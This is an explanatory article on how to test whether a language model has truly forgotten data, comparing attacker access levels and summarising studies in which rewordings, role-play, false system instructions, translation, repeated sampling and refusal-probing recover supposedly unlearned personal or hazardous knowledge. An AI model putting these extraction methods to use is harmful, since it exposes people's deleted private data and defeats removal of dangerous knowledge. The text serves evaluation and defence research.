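# Attacker access in tests of whether a language model has forgotten

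## What the tests ask, and what an attacker may be allowed to see

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, or the system around it, so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Researchers call the data they want to remove the forget set, and the remaining training data, whose effect they want to keep, the retain set. The original model is the model before the removal, and the unlearned model is the model after it. The surest way to remove the forget set is exact unlearning, which means training again from the start without it. The resulting retrained model is the usual reference for perfect removal. Retraining a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Most work therefore concerns approximate unlearning, which edits the existing model with less computation and aims for the same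 result. Such an edit may not work, so it has to be tested.

Developers have three main reasons to make a model forget something, and researchers have built a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with scoring rules) for each. The first is personal data, which people can ask companies to erase under laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and a model that has learned all 200 must be made to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The second is copyright. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores models on six criteria after the removal of the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles. The third is hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which according to *Exploration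 Hacking* (2026) consists of 3,668 public multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.

### Why an answer can disappear while the knowledge stays

If an unlearned model answers "I don't know" to every question about a person, a tester still cannot tell whether the information remains extractable, as Maini and colleagues noted when they designed TOFU. Training spreads a fact over many parameters that also serve unrelated knowledge, as Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. An edit can therefore block the answer to one wording of a question but leave other ways to extract it.

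*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that had learned which genre an author named Kalkidan Abera writes in. The researchers used questions in Romanized Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters) to make the model unlearn this fact. The likelihood it gave to the right answer then fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Romanized Hindi. It barely moved, from 0.984 to 0.955, when the same question was in the native script, so a tester who used only Latin letters would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning had worked.

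Scores can also fall for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before unlearning. After RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, only 40% of its replies had the right format. Accuracy among those replies was still around 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Part of the drop therefore occurred because the model had lost some of its ability to reply in the right format.

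Findings of this kind have led to a stricter standard, the elicitation criterion, under which a developer may claim that knowledge is gone only if an attacker tries to extract it and fails. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, find it troubling that a model might be able to describe how to make a bioweapon and merely refrain from doing so. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) follows the same standard in recommending that testers report leakage across several data formats, on the grounds that a model has not truly unlearned information it can still produce in another format.

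A failed attack is evidence about that attack only, so a claim of removal means little until the tester has described the attacker. Not every purpose requires a test against the strongest attacker. Shankar and colleagues distinguish behavioural suppression, where the output stops under ordinary prompts, from representation-level attenuation, where the trace inside the model weakens, and from true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to a retrained one. In their view, suppression is enough against people who try to make a model recite copyrighted text under standard conditions, while personal data needs attenuation and hazardous knowledge needs true forgetting. No method they reviewed achieves true forgetting. These assignments are their judgement rather than a measurement, and someone worried about leaked weights could fairly set a higher bar for personal data.

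### One question on its way through the model

What an attacker can learn depends on how much of the model's computation they can see. Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn that a certain author comes from Spain, and an attacker types "Which country does she come from?" after the author's name.

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the model's layers, often several dozen of them. In every layer the weights, the parameters that training has set, transform the lists into new ones. The intermediate lists are the activations, or hidden states. After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row per token in its vocabulary, and this gives each possible next token a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into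 probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

An attacker with text-only access sees only the tokens that the sampler draws. With token-probability access, she also sees the logits or probabilities. With weight access, she can run the model on her own computer and see the whole computation, including the hidden states at each layer. She can also change the weights.

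Suppose the edit has lowered the probability of "Spain" to 0.01. A user who asks once has a 1% chance of seeing it. A text-only attacker who asks 20 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, but if the interface always returns the most probable token, she will never see "Spain" with this wording. An attacker who can read token probabilities finds the 0.01 in a single query, as long as the interface reports scores that far down the list. Even if the edit has lowered the final probability to zero, an attacker with the weights can still inspect earlier layers. For example, the logit lens multiplies an earlier layer's hidden state by the output matrix to show which words are already likely at that layer. Patil and colleagues often found a "deleted" answer among the likely words in the middle layers, even though it was gone by the last layer.

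An attacker with text-only access can see more than a single reply. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are language models that call tools and search stored documents as they work. An agent's text appears in six places: its reasoning, its calls to tools, the results the tools return, the documents it retrieves, the final answer and any summary it writes on request. In one example, a filter removed a man's date of birth from the final answer, but the tool result still contained it. The date was in a document store, so editing the model's weights could not have removed it. Still, the example shows that testing only the final answer assumes users see nothing else, and many products display more.

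### Counting candidates: AttackSuccess@B

Patil and colleagues turned the elicitation criterion into a number. The attacker has a question and runs some procedure on the model that yields a set of B candidate answers. B is the attack budget. The attack succeeds on that question if the right answer is anywhere in the set, and the score is the share of questions on which it succeeds:

AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ], with |Cᵢ| = B

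N is the number of questions, yᵢ is the right answer to question i, and Cᵢ is the candidate set. The bracket with the 1 in front equals one if the answer is in the set and zero if it is not.

Patil and colleagues count an answer as leaked if it appears in a list of B guesses, such as twenty, even when the attacker cannot tell which guess is right. They justify this with three kinds of attacker. The first, making password attempts, does not know the answer but can check up to B guesses, as a thief does at a login page. The second, in parallel pursuit, does not need to know which candidate is right because they can easily act on all of them, as when a harasser writes to every possible email address of a victim. The third is the data owner or a regulator, who already knows the answer and wants to confirm that the model no longer yields it. A person who asked for their work address to be deleted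 would hardly accept that it was gone if a simple method reliably produced it among B possibilities.

A tester asks an unlearned model for a woman's phone number in five different wordings, samples two replies to each, and gets ten different numbers, the seventh of which is hers. Under the older convention of B = 1, only the first candidate counts, so the tester would report no leak, but with B = 10 the attack succeeds. It should count as a success for all three attackers, because a stalker can dial all ten numbers in a few minutes, a fraudster can send the same message to all ten, and the woman herself can find her number in the list. If the tester repeats this for 50 people and the right number appears in 12 of the lists, AttackSuccess@10 is 12/50, or 24%.

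The measure is useful because it puts attackers with different access on one scale. An attacker with text-only access fills the budget with rewordings and samples, so 4 rewordings with 5 samples each make B = 20. An attacker with the weights can reach the same budget by taking the 5 most likely words from each of 4 layers. When Patil and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack at B = 20, the best attack on the weights recovered 38% of the deleted facts and the rewording attack recovered 29%.

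The formula doesn't account for lucky guesses, so it is less useful when an answer has few possible values. Ten random guesses at a seven-digit number include the right one about once in a million tries, so a 24% success rate on phone numbers suggests that the information came from the model. But a person's blood group is one of eight common types, and a list of all eight will contain it whatever the model has learned. Similarly, B = 4 always succeeds on a WMDP question with four options. In such cases a tester has to compare the score with guessing or, better, with a retrained model, which may infer some answers from its remaining training data. The formula is also harder to apply to long answers. Patil and colleagues restricted their experiments to one-token answers, where checking a list is trivial, but it is harder to check whether one of twenty rambling descriptions of a laboratory procedure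 contains the procedure.

### Four access levels

Papers usually describe an attacker's access as "black-box" or "white-box", but the meanings of these terms vary between papers. For Patil and colleagues, a black-box attacker receives randomly sampled text. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the black-box attacker receives the full list of prediction probabilities, which is much more information. Shankar and colleagues add a "grey-box" attacker, who knows the model's architecture or knows that the developer applied a particular unlearning procedure. It is safer to name what the attacker sees. Text, token probabilities and weights give an attacker progressively more access. For each level, the last column of the table shows what the attacker gains from two-version access, which is the ability to query or inspect the original model as well.

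| Access level | What the attacker sees or can change | Who typically has it | What access to the original model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Sampled replies; in some products also reasoning, tool calls and search results | Any user of a chatbot or a hosted interface | Replies to the same prompt before and after the removal |
| Token-probability | The replies, plus probabilities or logits for possible next tokens | Customers of interfaces that return these scores; outside testers by agreement | The rise or fall in each token's probability |
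| Weight | All parameters and activations, which the attacker can read, edit or train further | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model; the developer's staff; a thief | The difference in every parameter and activation |

An attacker can have access to two versions of a model, from before and after unlearning, through text alone or through the weights, so two-version access is not a fourth level above weight access. A journalist who saved a chatbot's replies last month and asks the same questions today has text from both versions. Someone who downloaded the first release of an open-weight model and then its unlearned replacement has both sets of weights. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) assumes an attacker who has both sets of weights and part of the unlearning data. One of its attacks averages the difference between the two models' activations and removes that direction from the unlearned model.

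Researchers disagree about whether to give the attacker access to the original model as well as the unlearned one. The threat model in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* excludes this access, on the grounds that compliance normally requires an operator to take the original offline as soon as the new model is ready. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) also excludes it, even for an attacker who can download the unlearned weights. The compliance argument is reasonable for a model on the operator's own servers, but it fails for a file that strangers have already copied, and taking the original offline does not remove replies that users have saved. According to the review of earlier attacks in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), an attacker with both versions can compare them to recover the deleted data.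 The comparison can also make it easier to work out whether other texts, which nobody asked to delete, were in the training data.

### Budget, prior knowledge and goal

A threat model describes an attacker's access, budget, prior knowledge and goal. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) observe that most unlearning papers state no threat model. Of the 72 papers from 2024 in their survey, 82% relied on a set of forget questions and a set of retain questions. For their own tests, Thaker and colleagues assumed the weakest attacker they considered reasonable, a well-meaning user who asks on-topic questions in the benchmark's language, without using optimised strings or seeing the weights. Even this user could obtain supposedly unlearned information. They also quote Li and colleagues' caution that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false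 sense of model safety after unlearning".

Tests measure an attacker's budget in different units, and a figure in one can't be converted into another. Patil and colleagues' budget, B, counts candidate answers but not the computing used to find them. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), B counts queries to the model, and on one dataset, DUSK, the attack reached perfect accuracy with 100 of the 500 queries it was allowed. Yan and colleagues limit their weight-access attacker to 400 samples, 150 training steps and one graphics processor. They reason that an unlearning method that fails against this attacker is unlikely to withstand a stronger one. That is sound, but a method that survives 150 steps may still fail at 1,500.

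The attacker's prior knowledge is easy to overlook because the test often supplies it. In Patil and colleagues' tests, the attacker starts with a question that already names the person and the kind of fact. MUSE's test for verbatim copying prompts the model with the opening tokens of a passage and measures how closely the continuation matches the original, so it models an attacker who has the beginning of a text and wants the rest. Yan and colleagues give an attacker with access to the weights a small part of the forget set for relearning, which is brief further training that brings removed knowledge back. An attacker could plausibly have part of a novel that any library lends, but is much less likely to have part of one patient's medical file, since the person who holds it may be the patient.

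An attacker may want to recover the removed content or only to detect that it was once there. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical model from which a developer has removed one patient's record. An outsider who can tell that the record was in the training data can link the patient to the disease without extracting any of the record's text. Working out whether a given text was in the training data is called membership inference, and it relies on models' tendency to give higher probability to text they were trained on. An unlearning method can therefore fail by leaving the record's probability too high or by lowering it so far below that of comparable records that the gap reveals the deletion.

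A method that succeeds against one goal may fail against the other. Lee and colleagues tested eight methods. Most reduced verbatim copying and factual recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. Yan and colleagues later ran negative preference optimisation on the Harry Potter task. This method trains the model to give forget-set text a lower probability than the original model did. The resulting model scored zero on both copying and recall, so it would have passed a test of recovery alone. But its privacy-leakage score, which compares it with a retrained model, was −30.8, against a target range of −5 to 5. A negative score means that the removal did not go far enough.

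## Attackers who see only text or token probabilities

Most people who use a language model can only type prompts and read replies, which is the best reason to test a removal through the interface. If a stranger can type a question and get back a phone number that the developer claims to have deleted, the removal has failed in the product itself. Testers can conclude this without assuming a skilled attacker or a stolen model file.

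If a model leaks supposedly forgotten information through text, attackers with more access can get it too, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model and sample replies as a user does. But a model that reveals nothing in text may still reveal the information to someone who reads or retrains its weights. A tester at the interface can therefore refute a claim of removal with little effort, but can't establish that the claim holds against a stronger attacker.

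Some failures appear only in ordinary use. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) considered users who mean no harm, reach an unlearned model through an interface, and know nothing of its weights or training data. They found that the model can go wrong on a harmless question because the question contains a single token from the forget set. RMU, for example, trains the model to move the hidden states of forget-set text towards a fixed random vector. The model learns to link certain words with scrambled hidden states, and those words then disturb its answers to unrelated questions. Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model by tampering with its training data. A tester who only tries to recover deleted knowledge would miss this failure, because the model doesn't reveal any.

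Thaker and colleagues tested only with ordinary questions. They chose this "weakest reasonable" attacker to show that claims of unlearning fail even against it, and they think testers should move on to stronger attackers once a method withstands it. They also explain why small failures matter more in unlearning tests than in other benchmarks. Users learn that a model's score on a history quiz may vary when someone rewords the questions, but after unlearning, a reworded question may expose someone's private data.

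### Recovery by prompting alone

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, measured how much a determined text-only attacker can recover. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on the TOFU benchmark's invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods to each of its three forget sets. Two of the methods, which steer the model through its input without changing its weights, did poorly even on standard scores once the forget set grew. The team therefore attacked only the four methods that change the weights, and only on the smallest set, with 2 authors and 40 question-answer pairs.

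Yan and colleagues ran negative preference optimisation (NPO) on the Harry Potter task, and SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO. AltPO also penalises the forget-set answers, but it rewards plausible alternatives as well. RMU scrambles hidden states, as described above. TOFU's main score is Forget Quality, where a value near 1 means that a statistical test finds little difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO all scored above 0.91.

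A second language model wrote adversarial prompts, then revised and retried the ones that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed. Gupta and colleagues counted a score above 0.2 as a successful recovery. They used eight families of prompt: role-play, claims of authority, false system instructions, direct requests, hypothetical framings, multiple choice, structured reasoning and text completion. Each family had 40 questions, giving 320 replies per method and 1,280 in all.

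| Method | Forget Quality | Average recovery | Least effective family | Most effective family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | Multiple choice, 47.5% | System instructions, 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | Multiple choice, 50.0% | System instructions, 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | Multiple choice, 45.0% | Authority and system instructions, 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | Multiple choice, 70.0% | Completion, 95.0% |
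| Model before unlearning | – | 87.5% | – | – |

Forget Quality did not predict how well a method would withstand the attack. SimNPO was nearly indistinguishable from a retrained model by that measure, yet the attack recovered only about 13 points less from it than from the model before unlearning. Measured leakage also depended on the prompt family. Testing AltPO with only multiple-choice questions, the format WMDP uses, would have shown 45% leakage, half of what the authority prompts recovered.

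The absolute rates are harder to interpret, partly because of the judge. One team member read ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. In one disagreement, the reply said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge still scored it 0.739. In another, the reply revealed the right answer in full but scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Moving the threshold would have raised agreement to at most eight of the ten replies, and the false answer at 0.739 outscored five of the six genuine disclosures. Ten replies and one reader are too few to estimate an error rate, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

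They also compared the judge's scores with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and found a close correlation (r = 0.924). This is weaker support for the judge than it seems. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, decided against word overlap for TOFU because its reference answers are full sentences in which only a few words state the fact. A reply that gets the professions wrong can still share most of its words with the right answer. If the judge rewards this shared wording, its scores will correlate with ROUGE-L and be wrong on the same replies.

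The more serious gap is that Gupta and colleagues compared the attacked models only with the model before unlearning. They used a retrained model to compute Forget Quality but did not attack it, so nobody knows how often the judge would have reported a leak from a model never trained on the two authors. If that rate were 10%, NPO's 72.8% would mean that about four-fifths of the original model's advantage over the retrained model had survived. If it were 60%, a little under half would have survived.

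The rate could be well above zero, since some of TOFU's answers are easy to guess. The paper's featured example of a recovery from SimNPO is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and one of the disclosures in the audited replies is that he is male. Other recoveries can't be guesswork. AltPO's model named the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award in nearly the exact words of the reference, and NPO's model reproduced a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style. The experiment therefore shows that prompts can still extract real knowledge after these methods are applied, but not how much.

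Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them plainly. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) leaked, compared with 73% to 84% for adversarial English prompts. The two results are not directly comparable, because the translated questions had no adversarial framing and no retries, and a reply counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, which works badly across scripts because a correct reply in Arabic shares almost no words with an English reference. This problem would fit the results, since there were no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, and German had the most, at 10%. The German rate was also identical for all four methods, which would be odd if it reflected what each method had left behind. Given the Romanized Hindi case described earlier, in which a fact survived in the native script, a low rate on this test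 is weak evidence that other languages are safe.

Other text-only attacks have also succeeded. *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) used a helper model that still knew the Harry Potter books to break a deleted fact into related facts and write questions about each. On a Llama model that had supposedly forgotten the books, 62.5% of the resulting prompts retrieved forgotten facts. Half of the prompts showed that the model had lost knowledge it should have kept. Both figures are shares of prompts, not of facts, and people had already filtered the questions by hand. The attacker needs a source that knows the answers, so the method suits an auditor better than someone looking for a secret.

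### Accuracy that rises from almost nothing

Percentage increases can mislead when a model has nearly stopped answering. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU, which trains the model to make larger errors on forget-set text. They reworded multiple-choice questions, translated them, or added five solved questions from an unrelated subject, such as law, before each one. They report that accuracy rose by as much as 1,750%.

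After unlearning with LLMU, a Llama-3 model scored 1.0% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions in English and 17.8% on the same questions in Farsi. The original model scored 46.6%, and random guessing would score 25%. The unlearned model fell below chance because it usually replied with something that wasn't one of the four options. When it did choose an option, it was right 51.4% of the time in English and 46.8% of the time in Farsi. Dividing its overall accuracy by its accuracy when it chose an option shows that it chose one for about 2% of the English questions and about 38% of the Farsi ones. The translation made the model answer more often, and its answers were about as good as the original model's. That points to suppression rather than removal, although the few questions it answered in English may have been unusually easy.

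The paper's other results are clearer. Giving the same kind of model five solved questions raised its accuracy on a general biology test from 11.7% to 39.6%, compared with 69.6% for the original model. On WMDP, however, none of the rewordings recovered meaningful accuracy from the Llama model treated with RMU. A tester should therefore report overall accuracy, the share of questions the model answered, and accuracy on those questions.

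### Asking the same question many times

The tests so far mostly change the wording of the prompt. An attacker can also repeat the same prompt and may get a different answer, because most chatbots draw their words at random from the model's probabilities. Many tests exclude this by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. According to *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), the usual definition of memorisation has the same flaw, since it counts a text as extractable only if greedy decoding produces it. The paper recommends reporting the probability of leakage instead of a yes or no.

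The chance of a leak grows with each reply, as in the earlier example where 20 replies gave an 18% chance of seeing "Spain". If each reply has a probability p of containing the deleted answer and replies are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in k replies is

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, as in that example, the chance reaches about 47% after 64 replies and 72% after 128.

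Reisizadeh and colleagues built this into a score called leak@k. A tester samples k replies to a question, scores each between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals, and keeps the highest score. Leak@k is the expected value of that maximum, averaged over questions. Sampling exactly k replies gives a noisy estimate, so they sample 200 and average over every possible group of k among them. If 2 of the 200 replies leak, the chance that a random group of 64 contains at least one of the two is

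1 − (136 × 135) / (200 × 199) ≈ 54%

This estimate is higher than the 47% above because it starts from two observed leaks. A model with a true leak rate of 1% will sometimes produce no leaks in 200 replies, and over many repetitions the estimates average 47%.

The table gives some of their results on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each figure is the share of questions for which a separate model judged that at least one of k replies implied the right answer.

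| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| After RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model never saw the deleted authors, but it answered 62% of the questions correctly within 128 tries. It can do this by guessing, because an author's field or home town has a limited number of plausible values. The same thing happened with a question based on MUSE's news articles about which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. One of the retrained model's 64 replies was 669, which is correct.

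In the table, NPO leaked on nearly three-quarters of the questions at 128 replies. That was 12 points more than the retrained model, compared with 26 points more for the original model. NPO therefore removed a little over half of the original's excess at 128 replies, and about two-thirds at a single reply. Repeated sampling did expose knowledge that a single reply hid, but much less than the raw leak rates suggest.

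During unlearning, RULE samples many replies from the current model, adds those that leak to the forget set and trains again. Its score of 4.1% is far below what a model with no knowledge of the authors would get. Reisizadeh and colleagues count this as success, since they want the score to start low and grow slowly with k. That aim is sensible for hazardous instructions, where it doesn't matter if the model does worse than an ignorant one. It may not be sensible for a person's data, because someone who asks for a man's birthplace 128 times and gets every plausible city except one can guess that the missing city is the answer. A developer who wants the model to behave as though it had never seen the data should aim for the retrained model's scores, and both BLUR-NPO and RULE fell below them.

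The sampling settings also affect what a text-only attacker can see. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top-p mattered more than temperature. With top-p at 0.2, leakage stayed almost flat as k grew, even at a high temperature, because the most likely token often has a probability above 0.2 by itself, which keeps the deleted answer out of the draw. With top-p at 1.0, leakage grew with k even at a low temperature. A developer who tests with the product's default settings should check whether customers can change them.

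Sampling also can't rule out rare leaks. If none of 200 replies leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sends 200 queries would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one leak.

### What token probabilities add

An attacker who can read token probabilities doesn't have to wait for a rare reply. To see an answer at least once with 95% confidence, a text-only attacker needs

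k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

samples, which is roughly 3/p. For p = 1% this is 299 samples. For p = 0.01% it is about 30,000. Someone who can read the probability of the answer's token needs one query in either case. On TOFU's largest forget set, with 400 questions, a tester would need about 12 million replies to find answers at the 0.01% level by sampling, and 400 queries to read their first tokens.

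The first token often carries most of the information. Reisizadeh and colleagues observed that once a model produces the first sensitive token, it assigns high probability to the rest. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.95, each given the ones before it. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.9%, and almost all of the suppression is at the first token.

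How much an attacker gains from seeing token probabilities depends on what they already know. Sampling returns the answer in words, while a probability is most useful to someone who has a candidate answer to look up, such as a regulator, a data subject or a tester with the forget set. A stranger has to work out which of the likely tokens matters. A small probability on the correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembers it. A retrained model might also give "Spain" a probability of 0.01 as the birthplace of an author with a Spanish name, so the tester still has to compare the unlearned model with the retrained one.

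Some tests are impractical with text output alone. Membership inference depends on how probable a given passage is under the model, even if the model would rarely write it. The tester adds up the logarithms of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and compares the total with the totals for similar passages the model never saw. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of one half, the chance of sampling the passage word for word is 0.5⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵. A tester with access to token probabilities can compute this chance in one pass through the model.

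Scores that compare whole distributions also require likelihoods. TOFU's truth ratio divides the average likelihood of several wrong answers by the likelihood of a reworded right answer. A model trained on an author might give the right answer 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.04 on average, for a ratio of 0.1. A model that knows nothing about the author might give 0.050 and 0.045, for a ratio of 0.9. The tester computes the ratio for each question on both the unlearned model and a retrained one, then tests statistically whether the two sets of ratios differ. Forget Quality is the p-value of that test, so it requires likelihoods from both models.

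This also explains how Forget Quality can be high while prompts still recover answers. A p-value near 1 means the test found no difference, but with 40 questions it would detect only a large one. Sample size isn't the whole explanation, because NPO, SimNPO and AltPO still scored above 0.94 with 400 questions. The likelihoods describe how the model responds to the plain question, and Gupta and colleagues' attackers asked in other ways. Their membership-inference score had the same limitation. SimNPO came closest to the ideal value of zero, at 4.28, but the attacks still succeeded on 74.7% of attempts. Greater access let these testers measure responses to one kind of question more precisely, but it did not make up for leaving out the others.

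*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* examines whether logits reveal more than text. The team tested eight unlearning methods across three model families by asking WMDP's biology questions plainly, reworded, translated and with filler text in front. For the text score, they took the letter the model wrote as its answer and assigned 25%, the value of a random guess, if it wrote anything else. For the logit score, they took whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest logit, regardless of what the model wrote.

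The two scores agreed closely, so *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* concludes that the models were not hiding answers behind a refusal or a broken format. The methods themselves fell into different groups:

- RMU, PB&J and RR (methods that alter or redirect hidden states) kept roughly the same accuracy whatever the prompt, and the models kept most of their general ability.
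- TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and RMU with adversarial training also resisted the prompts, but the models did worse on general questions. Some of their resistance may simply be lost ability.
- ELM kept the model's general ability and the right answer format, with accuracy of around 30%. Filler text in Hindi before the question raised this to 57.3%, against 66.5% for the model before unlearning.

The largest recovery in the study came from changing the prompt, which any user can do, and reading logits added little. The result for logits is narrow in scope. With four options, a single letter already reveals the model's first choice, and the logit score uses only which letter ranked highest. It ignores how far ahead that letter was, which is the information probabilities add to a sampled answer. The study offers no evidence about open questions, such as a person's address, where the right answer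 may be ranked fiftieth and never appear in text.

The study's results are also closer to those of Doshi and Cooper Stickland than they first appear. Doshi and Cooper Stickland found 14.6% accuracy on the same questions for Zephyr-7B after RMU, while the later study found about 30%. But they counted replies in the wrong format as errors, and the later study counted them as guesses. Giving 25% credit for the roughly 63% of questions the model failed to answer raises the earlier result to about 30% as well.

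### Finding out what was removed

In all of the attacks above, the attacker knows what to ask. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (September 2026) shows that a text-only attacker can sometimes work out the question. The attack, Targeted Active Search, exploits methods that train a model to refuse. If a hospital's assistant answers most questions about a patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests the link between the patient and HIV that someone wanted to delete. The paper calls this target leakage, and uses content leakage for cases where the model reveals the answer itself.

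The attacker sees only the model's replies, not the forget set, the weights or the original model, but she has a collection of questions that the developer did not delete. She takes names and common question forms from these and looks for combinations that the model refuses. Trying every combination would take 804,138 queries on TOFU, so she keeps running estimates of how suspicious each name is and how informative each question form is, and directs queries to where refusals accumulate. A question form that draws refusals for every name loses weight because it doesn't help distinguish between names. Finally, she retests the leading candidates equally and rebuilds the likely deleted questions from the name she has identified.

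The researchers tried this on three models and three unlearning methods, with one deleted name or pair of names at a time. It identified the right target in every run. On TOFU it used 5,000 queries, and with early stopping about 2,500. It also recovered most of the deleted questions, though with many false positives:

| Benchmark | Query limit | Deleted questions recovered | Reconstructed questions that were really deleted |
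|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 500 | 86.1% | 68.0% |
| PISTOL | 1,000 | 95.4% | 65.8% |
| TOFU | 5,000 | 87.3% | 57.6% |

A reconstructed question counted as matching a deleted one if a language model classified the two as being on the same topic, even if the wording differed. But an attacker can learn something from the topic alone, such as that a company made a model refuse questions about a particular person's psychiatric care.

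Strongly suppressing answers did not protect against the attack. On PISTOL, a benchmark about relations between pairs of entities, the outputs of models treated with NPO shared no words with the deleted answers, yet the attack recovered 96.1% of the deleted questions. NPO and DPO, a related method that teaches the model to prefer a refusal, also made the models refuse some neighbouring questions. This lowered the attack's precision, but it still recovered more than 94% of the deleted questions on average. LUNAR, which steers hidden states towards those of questions the model can't answer, gave more protection, with 78.0% recovered. The researchers suggest that a defence should make deleted and ordinary questions indistinguishable from outside, but they haven't built one.

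The attack's main weakness is that the deleted name has to appear in the questions the attacker already holds. It did in the experiments, because they removed only some of the facts about each person. This setup fits a public figure with one private fact to hide. If a private individual asks a company to delete everything about her, her name may appear in no retained question, and the attacker would need a list of names from elsewhere, such as a staff directory. The attack also had trouble counting deletions. With two deleted authors on TOFU, it ranked both above everyone else in every run, but for one pair it reported the right number of deletions in only four of nine runs. The researchers note that token probabilities might make the search easier, because a model can become more likely to refuse without refusing in the reply a user sees, but they did not test this.

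## Attackers who hold the weights of the unlearned model

The attackers described so far could use only the model's outputs. An attacker who holds the weights can also read the hidden states at any layer and change them before the next layer runs.

One reason to test with access to the weights is that developers sometimes claim to have removed information from them. A tester can check whether a chatbot still gives out a phone number by asking for it, but a claim that the number is gone from the model is about the weights, which a tester can inspect. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that researchers often promise removal from the weights and then check only that the information doesn't appear in replies. They count unlearning as failed if anyone can recover significant accuracy on the material without teaching it to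 the model again.

Patil and colleagues give two practical reasons for the same standard. If a developer deletes a fact from the weights, no prompt can bring it out, including prompts nobody has invented yet. And many developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough technical skill can inspect them. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, add that testing with prompts can never be complete, because there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. They borrow a rule from safety engineering, where engineers design a building to bear several times the load they expect. How well tampering tests predict what users of an interface can extract is a separate question.

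Under this standard, some methods that work well at the interface don't count as unlearning. Łucki and colleagues left out Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, even though it had the best WMDP scores they knew of. That method puts a detector in front of an unchanged model and adds noise to the input when the detector recognises a forbidden topic. Its developers ask only that the outputs match those of a retrained model, but Łucki and colleagues see no difference between this and a filter that refuses to answer. The dispute is partly about the word "unlearning", but it also matters in practice because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the detector.

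### The logit lens

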